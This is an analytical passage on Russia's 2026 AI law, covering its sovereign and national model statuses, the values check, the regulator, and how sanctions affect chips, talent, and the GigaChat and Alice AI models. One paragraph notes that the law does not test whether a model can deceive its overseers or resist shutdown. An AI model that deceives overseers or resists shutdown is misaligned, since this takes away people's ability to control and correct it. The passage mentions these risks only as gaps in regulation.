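The bill reached the Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. Deputies passed it in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July, less than two weeks after it arrived. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ, *On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The serious bargaining had taken place before the bill reached parliament.

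### What the law requires

The law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above that of humans. The model must also have at least one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo says the law does not cover specialised systems such as product recommendations, computer vision and traditional machine learning. Firm.One's *Law on supporting the development of AI technologies* (2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples of models the law covers.

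State support goes only to models with sovereign or national status. For either status, the developer must be a company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens without another nationality, control more than half the votes. Users' requests must be processed, and the data stored, in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. The model must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

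Sovereign and national models differ in how they are built. For a sovereign model, the developer must carry out every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training and the initial coefficients. For a national model, the developer must control the essential characteristics but may use open-source components, including foreign models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These rules are far looser than the March draft, which required Russian developers and Russian datasets for both types. A foreign partner can hold up to half the votes, so Denuo expects joint ventures to be possible.

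Copyright gives developers another reason to seek sovereign or national status for their models. They may train such models on protected works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is public and no technical barrier restricts access to it. Denuo assumes that they will not have to pay. But the values check comes after training, when the developer has already used the works, and it is unclear what happens if the model fails.

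The rules for everyone else are light. Providers must tell users who owns the rights to generated content and how they may use it. People who create audio or video with a large model must be able to add an AI warning, as must users who post it on platforms with more than 500,000 Russian visitors a day, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). This helps honest users but does little about deepfakes, since people who want to deceive others will not label them. The March draft would have required large platforms to add missing labels or delete the material.

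The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on status, labelling, copyright and developers' duties take effect on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for sovereign or national models, other models already in use there on that date can stay until 1 September 2032, provided their data remains in Russia. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) reports that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties for breaking the law.

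Many of the rules that affect AI companies are in other legislation. The personal data law still applies to personal information in public training material, so the copyright exception does not make web scraping legally safe. Firm.One points to a bill that would class AI as a strategic activity. As worded in July, it could require government approval of foreign investment even in companies that merely use AI components. The March draft may also return, since Firm.One listed it in mid-July among the federal laws still in progress. Its provisions on citizens' rights and incident reporting could therefore reappear in a separate act.

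### By-laws and the values check

The law leaves most of its detail to the government. On 27 November Mintsifry published draft by-laws for public discussion, most of which should take effect on 1 March 2027. Prime's *Mintsifry has drawn up documents on regulating AI models* (2026) reported that the drafts would require the developer of a national model to control the model's essential characteristics on its own and to be free to retrain it, even in ways that change what it does. That should exclude a thin Russian interface on top of somebody else's model.

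Sostav's *Mintsifry has drawn up rules for regulating and developing AI* (2026) describes the route to either status:

1. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming tests the model and issues an opinion.
2. The developer applies to Mintsifry, which checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
3. The government commission on digital development decides, on a proposal from its AI subcommittee.
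4. Mintsifry enters the model in a public register.

Developers would then have priority for state support and could request government data for training, except personal data and legally protected secrets.

TV Rain's *Mintsifry has drawn up rules for checking AI models against traditional values* (2026) describes the test in the most detail. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and number of parameters, show that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the programming interface. The institute would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. Money for the test would come from the federal budget.

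How strict this is depends on the reference answers. A 2022 presidential decree lists the traditional values, which include human dignity, patriotism, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. These values are broad enough to support very different answers to the same question. The drafts also provide for the institute to publish its test tasks, at most once a year. Publication would let outsiders see what the state considers a correct answer, but also let developers train their models on the tasks.

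The institute, which Sostav calls an independent laboratory, is independent of the large developers, but it is a state institute and hosts one of the research centres that the federal project subsidises. Sostav reported that in August the plan had been to use more than one accredited laboratory.

### Mintsifry's status as regulator

Mintsifry asked for considerably more power than it received. In July it proposed 20 new functions for itself, according to SecurityLab's *Mintsifry is being prepared for the role of chief AI regulator* (2026). They include coordinating the use of AI in government and key industries, choosing priorities for adoption and reviewing regional programmes, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Mintsifry is given powers to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). sl.legal expected the proposal to make the ministry the primary regulator of AI.

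In November the government adopted a shorter list of powers in Resolution 1461. Mintsifry now analyses the development of large foundation models, proposes improvements to their regulation, advises public bodies on using them and designs incentives, according to ComNews's *Mintsifry receives new powers in AI* (2026). Vyacheslav Degtyarev of the IT company K2 NeuroTech told ComNews that the resolution neither imposed new requirements on business nor started a funding programme. Financial support may follow, since in October the ministry was planning loans and pilot grants worth up to 10 billion roubles a year, according to Kommersant's *Government to consider expanding Mintsifry's powers to coordinate AI* (2026).

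Mintsifry is the main regulator of large models only in a limited sense. It drafts the rules and would keep the register, but under its drafts the security agencies could object to an application and a government commission would make the final decision. As of early December, Resolution 1461 was in force, while the rules on status and values were still drafts.

### What the rules treat as a risk

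The Code of Ethics and the March draft dealt mainly with harm to people. The final law gives more prominence to security, values and dependence on foreign technology. Putin explained the concern about values in remarks that TV Rain reported in November. He said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models.

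This argument has some merit, because training shapes how a model answers political and moral questions, and its users may not notice. But the same concern applies to a government that decides which answers are correct, and the law contains no obvious protection against that.

The law does very little about loss of control, meaning a system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they cannot reliably stop. Developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical security measures, set rules for operating, updating and retiring the model, and keep documentation detailed enough for someone to judge whether it is safe to use. These duties are sensible, and rules for retiring a model at least address how to switch it off. But they do not include testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. The security agencies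 could ask for such tests before approving a model's status, though the published accounts of the drafts do not mention any.

The law also does not single out the most capable models. Its threshold of one billion parameters is low, and Denuo notes that businesses already use models with three billion or more. The three duties apply only to developers with sovereign or national status. The world's strongest models are foreign and cannot qualify, so their developers have fewer safety duties under this law than the developer of a small Russian model that qualifies.

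Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko defends the law as a way to identify Russian AI so that the state can support it and encourage its use in critical areas. He said in Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) that models must fully comply with Russian law and traditional values. His argument for giving Russian AI a separate status is reasonable, since a government that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it or expose its data, but it is a much weaker defense of how the law treats citizens' rights. The law firms' summaries of the final text include none of the five rights in the March draft, and the state could have supported Russian developers without dropping those rights.

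Since 2023 a centre under Roskomnadzor has used an AI system called Oculus to search images and videos for banned content, including drug promotion, calls for unauthorised protests and what Russian law calls LGBT propaganda. The 2026 law excludes specialised computer vision, so it probably does not cover this kind of image recognition. The March draft might not have covered it either, because Roskomnadzor could have argued that the work fell under the exemption for law enforcement.

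The Unified Biometric System stores face images and voice recordings so that banks and other organisations can identify people remotely. A law of December 2022 makes enrolment voluntary and forbids organisations from refusing service to anyone who declines. This safeguard does not depend on the 2026 AI law. That law gives no extra protection to people the system misidentifies, because the matching software is too specialised to count as a large foundation model.

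## How sanctions affect chips, specialists and Russian models

Sanctions have hurt Russian AI most by cutting off the processors that developers need to train large models. Russia already depended on foreign chips before the sanctions, and sanctions caused only part of its shortage of specialists and very little of its shortage of electricity.

### Export controls and indirect imports

Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US government began requiring licences for exports of most chips, computers and telecoms equipment to Russia, and said it would refuse most applications. The rules also covered many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The EU, Japan,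 South Korea and Taiwan imposed similar controls. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and the ban now extends to newer processors such as the H200 and B200.

Russian companies turned to intermediaries. In spring 2022 the government legalised "parallel import", the import of goods without the brand owner's consent. A company in a third country buys the hardware and re-exports it, which may break Western law but not Russian law. The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records and found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to NV (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet. Over 300 companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China took part, and most made only one shipment. That makes enforcement difficult, because a supplier may have left the trade by the time anyone identifies it.

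Parallel imports of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian firm Kodik in CNews' *Russian business seeks new supply channels for GPU servers* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) gives the same drop in servers and credits Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, so the two reports may share one origin. The numbers are hard to reconcile with Yle's total, since even 2,000 servers at €100,000 each would have cost €200 million in 2024 alone. The discrepancy may arise because customs records often name the company that assembled a server but not the maker of its chips.

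The export ban was already in force in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain the later fall. In December 2023 the US threatened to sanction foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's defence industry, which made many banks wary of all Russian customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes worldwide shortages of GPUs and memory chips, so Russian companies also face more competition for the same hardware. bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia.

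### Chinese chips and Russian ones

China, the obvious alternative supplier, has not filled the gap. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went there in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips. A person who knew about the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive (*Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first, and, according to bne IntelliNews, Russian companies wait in line for years.

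Some Chinese hardware does reach Russia. The IT group Rubytech announced in August that it had tested Russian language models on Chinese GPUs, according to CNews' *Rubytech tests Russian LLMs on Chinese GPUs* (2026). T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips* describes a closed AI infrastructure at Moscow State University that also relies on Chinese GPUs, and concludes that Russia's dependence is shifting from the United States to China.

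Domestic accelerators, meaning chips specialised for AI, are still years away. bne IntelliNews expects those from the Russian designer Baikal around 2029–2030, and says their planned performance is already behind Nvidia's latest products. Sanctions also exposed Russia's decades-old weakness in chip manufacturing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Russia's most advanced processors until 2022, when it stopped because of the sanctions. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) reported that Russian factories could make only 90-nanometre chips and were exploring 65-nanometre ones, a technology from the mid-2000s.

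In October 2026, a working group under a government subcommittee proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in the "trusted" equipment that runs critical infrastructure and state systems, because Russia had no domestic equivalent (CNews, *Foreign graphics processors to be allowed in critical infrastructure*, 2026).

### Computing power, money and electricity

Decree 124 set a target of at least 1 exaflop of combined supercomputer power in Russia by 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The 2022 figure matches the total for the seven Russian machines then on the Top500, the main international ranking of supercomputers. Yandex owned three of them and Sberbank two, and those five supplied about 94% of the power. The American machine El Capitan alone reached 1.7 exaflops when it topped the list in November 2024.

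Whether Russia meets the target may depend on how officials measure computing power. The Top500 list measures high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision, at which the same hardware does far more calculations per second. Moscow State University rates its MSU-270 computer, opened in 2023, at 400 petaflops for AI work, which would be 40% of the target if officials used that measure.

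In March 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved a supercomputer roadmap that includes common requirements for shared supercomputer centres, rules on who gets access, a new generation of the national research network and a programme to develop Russian algorithms and software, according to www1.ru's *Mishustin approved a roadmap for supercomputers*. The science ministry coordinates it, and Mintsifry is one of many participants, along with the state corporations Rosatom, Rostec and Roscosmos. Better sharing would help researchers who have no supercomputer of their own. But www1.ru expects the plan to integrate existing centres rather than build new ones, so it would do little to increase total computing capacity.

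| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $635–665 billion (all capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026) | $1.5–2.5 billion (all companies' budgets for AI hardware) |
| Data-centre power | 1.3 gigawatts (one xAI campus near Memphis) | 1.2–1.7 gigawatts (the whole country) |

These figures come from bne IntelliNews. The spending comparison exaggerates the gap because the American companies also buy land, buildings and ordinary servers, but no plausible correction would close a gap of at least 250 times.

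Sanctions explain some of the low spending on AI, because they have raised prices and cut Russian companies off from Western capital. But investment was already weak in 2020, two years before the invasion, when the government cut the federal AI project's proposed budget by about three quarters. Demand is also limited. In 2024 Sergey Golitsyn of the IT company T1 said that more than 60% of organisations spent less than 1% of their digital technology budgets on AI. He blamed long projects and slow returns.

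Electricity is mainly a domestic problem. Grid companies in the Moscow region, where most AI developers are based, are refusing to connect new data centres because they lack capacity, bne IntelliNews reported. A company that manages to import servers might therefore be unable to run them nearby. At Sberbank's AI Journey conference in November 2026, Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks.

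After Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission, according to AsiaOne. The decree may help with training models, but it is less useful for running sovereign or national models, because the 2026 law requires their developers to process users' requests in Russia.

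### Specialists and the response to emigration

In March 2022 the Russian Association for Electronic Communications, an industry body, estimated that 50,000–70,000 IT specialists had already left and that another 70,000–100,000 might follow in April. That December, Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, told the Duma that about 100,000 had left during the year and not returned, roughly 10% of IT companies' staff. He added that 80% of those abroad still worked for Russian companies.

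In August 2023 he estimated the country's shortage of IT specialists at 500,000–700,000, according to bne IntelliNews. If both of his estimates are right, emigration accounts for at most a fifth of the shortage, and less if most emigrants kept their Russian jobs. Head counts may understate the damage to AI, however, because the success of a large training run can depend on a few experienced researchers. People left because of the war and, from September 2022, to avoid mobilisation, and some foreign employers moved their staff out, so it is misleading to blame sanctions for most of the departures.

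The government reacted within a week of the invasion. Mintsifry accredits IT companies, and accreditation is the way into most of the benefits:

- Companies paid no federal or regional profit tax from 2022 to 2024 and pay 5% from 2025 to 2030, if most of their income comes from IT.
- They paid reduced social contributions of 7.6% on salaries, which the government raised to 15% for 2026.
- Employees could get mortgages at 5%. In August 2024 the government raised the rate to 6% and excluded homes in Moscow and St Petersburg.
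- Young men with suitable degrees can defer military service while they work for an accredited company. Specialists at these companies could also get exemption from the 2022 mobilisation.

Deferment was probably the most effective of these measures, because employees lose it if they leave the company. But there is little evidence that the package worked. Shadayev's estimate of 100,000 departures came nine months after the benefits began, and nobody knows how many more people would have left without them. The federal AI research centres kept almost all their staff in 2022, but they also had generous grants. Some of the measures are now less generous, although HSE's 2024 survey still found many AI users short of specialists.

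### GigaChat and Alice AI

The state relies heavily on two developers. The first is Sberbank, which now calls itself Sber. The state owns just over half its shares. Sber launched its GigaChat models in April 2023 and also backs AIRI, a Moscow AI research institute. The second is Yandex, the country's largest search company, which sells the Alice AI family, which includes language, image and search models. A consortium of Russian investors bought Yandex's business from its Dutch parent company in 2024.

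Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, argues that the 2026 law entrenches a monopoly of these two firms. The AI Alliance says its members are the main foundation of Russia's sovereign AI, but its chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, is also Sberbank's first deputy chairman. The supercomputer figures support Kasperskaya's argument, since few other companies have the hardware to train a large model from scratch.

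The shortage of computing power also affects how companies build models. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Training normally starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of words, but a developer can avoid most of this work by starting from another developer's published weights. Yandex did this with Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Yandex's documentation, as quoted by bne IntelliNews, starting Alice AI LLM from the weights of Qwen3-235B made training about ten times faster than starting from random ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded from its tests that the models of T-Bank, MTS and the online retailer Wildberries also build on Qwen.

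Sber's page for *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, by contrast, describes models trained from scratch without foreign base weights. The developers acknowledge taking inspiration from the design of DeepSeek V3, another Chinese model, and the newer *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* still uses a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of an earlier version, GigaChat MAX. Borrowing a published design saves research time, but the developer still has to pay for the whole training run.

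In September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, a model it had trained from scratch. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, a seventh as many as Alice AI LLM uses, according to CNews' *Yandex releases powerful sovereign AI* (2026). The cost of training depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the amount of text, so this design makes a fully Russian training run much cheaper. Yandex calls the model experimental.

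Applying the 2026 law's tests gives different answers for the three models:

| Test | GigaChat | Alice AI LLM | Alice AI Foundation LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian control of the developer | Yes, through the state | Probably | Probably |
| Data centres in Russia | Sber has its own | Yandex has its own | Yandex has its own |
| Every stage by the developer, including initial weights | Yes, by Sber's account | No, Qwen weights | Yes, by Yandex's account |
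| Check against law and traditional values | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |
| Likeliest status | Sovereign | National | Sovereign |

Yandex "probably" meets the law's nationality rule, but that depends on who controls its investors. Alice AI LLM could qualify as national because Alibaba's licence lets Yandex freely retrain and alter the model. None of the three models can have official status before 1 March 2027, so for now "sovereign" is the companies' own description.

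The values check could be harder for Yandex than the technical tests. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called the creator of Yandex's Alice assistant "a terrible coward" after Alice would not answer a question about monuments to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. It also lists ideological restrictions, along with emigration and sanctions, as causes of Russia's difficulties in AI.

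### How good the models are

Sber's own results put *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* close to DeepSeek V3.2, with an average of 60.1 against 61.0 over 15 tests.

| Test | What it measures | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA Text | Russian-language tasks | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Working through a command line | 13.5 | 29.2 |

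The average hides a large weakness in the last of these, which is closest to what AI agents do. DeepSeek V3.2 was also no longer DeepSeek's newest generation. In Sber's comparison of untuned base models, its own scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash on general tasks (72.3 against 71.9) and had a larger lead on code, but V4 Flash is a smaller model.

Yandex reports that its 80-billion-parameter model scored 50.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 50.4 for a Qwen model and 38.1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model also led on factual questions in Russian, according to iXBT's *Yandex opens an 80-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch* (2026). Yandex designed two of the Russian tests itself, partly from its own users' queries. Yandex also says that Alice AI LLM Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of comparisons on business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex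 challenges GPT* (2026). GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap model, so this result is evidence that Alice AI LLM Flash is good value, but it doesn't show that it matches the leading models.

Outsiders are more sceptical. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed fairly basic tasks. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat team's own paper, reports scores on HumanEval, a coding test, of 0.378 for the open model and 0.871 for the closed GigaChat 2 MAX. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, considered this jump improbable in *Import AI 417* (2025), but found the Russian-language scores more believable. Sber has since published the weights of its flagship, which lets others check its results and makes this objection less important. ITMO University's 2026 study also found Russian models strong on local tasks, according to Computerra's *Russian LLMs hold top places in local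 tasks* (2026).

Gref estimated in September that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and blamed a lack of computing power, according to Computerra's *Russian AI models lack the computing power to compete with China* (2026). Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed that conditions were difficult, according to BFM.ru's *Sber and Yandex acknowledge that Russian AI lags* (2026). Half a year seems plausible for the standard tests but too optimistic for agents. Sber and Yandex both want state help with hardware, so they have a reason to blame the lag on a hardware shortage.

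### Why officials dropped the ban on foreign models

The oil company Rosneft, which is close to the Kremlin, called the March draft's requirement for Russian developers and datasets technically unfeasible, according to Charter97's *Sanctions have left Russia without advanced chips for AI* (2026). It wanted developers to be allowed to use public internet data, such as Wikipedia, wherever the servers were. The Association of European Businesses, the Chamber of Commerce and Industry and others objected that no Russian model met the draft's criteria, according to *Inside Russia's Sovereign AI Plan and Why It May Not Work* from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

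A ban would have removed models that businesses use widely. On Yandex's own cloud platform for businesses, Yandex models handled only 54% of the text processed in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 7.5%. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year because they were cheaper and easier to pay for.

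The most likely reason for the retreat in June is therefore that a strict ban would have taken working tools from Russian companies and disqualified most of the models meant to replace them. Open models also pose less of a sovereignty problem than foreign online services, because a company can run them on its own servers, where nobody abroad can switch them off. The final version kept some of the original aim. CNews reported that public administration, critical infrastructure and state information systems would be the first areas where the government could require sovereign AI.

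### The search for partners

Russia has tried to offset its isolation through diplomacy. In December 2024 Putin announced an international AI alliance with associations from BRICS countries, including China, India and Brazil, and a few weeks later he told the government and Sberbank to deepen cooperation on AI with China. The results so far are modest. Russian developers use Chinese open models heavily, but those models are available to anyone, and The Moscow Times judged in early 2025 that Chinese laboratories were largely uninterested in the Russian market.

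Kazakhstan, a fellow member of the Eurasian Economic Union, is a more promising partner. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin in November 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome there, according to AsiaOne. A month earlier, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding had said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, several times more than the dozens of GPU servers that reportedly reached Russia in 2026. Russian companies might hope to rent such capacity, but Kazakhstan would risk its own chip supply by letting them. It has joined both the American-led and the Chinese AI initiatives, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) explains, and needs good relations with Washington to keep buying chips.

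Russia also wants to export its AI. Vedyakhin says demand is strong in the Global South and in countries that cannot afford to develop sovereign AI, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*. Sber would adapt a model to each country's needs. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* (2026) objects that Russia is selling a model of state control. Buyers would also have to consider whether a supplier so short of chips could support them for long.

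The argument for sovereignty became stronger in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski use this case to show that governments can lose access to foreign AI within days. They also find that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They think other states can realistically control how they run and govern models, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The available figures on chips, power and spending do not support the claim by Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's information policy committee, that Russia is a third competitor in the race.

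In international talks on AI governance, Russia favours the United Nations over groups led by Western states. In July 2025 it joined the other BRICS countries in a statement calling for a UN-centred system and respect for national sovereignty. It is much less willing to accept limits on military AI. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported.
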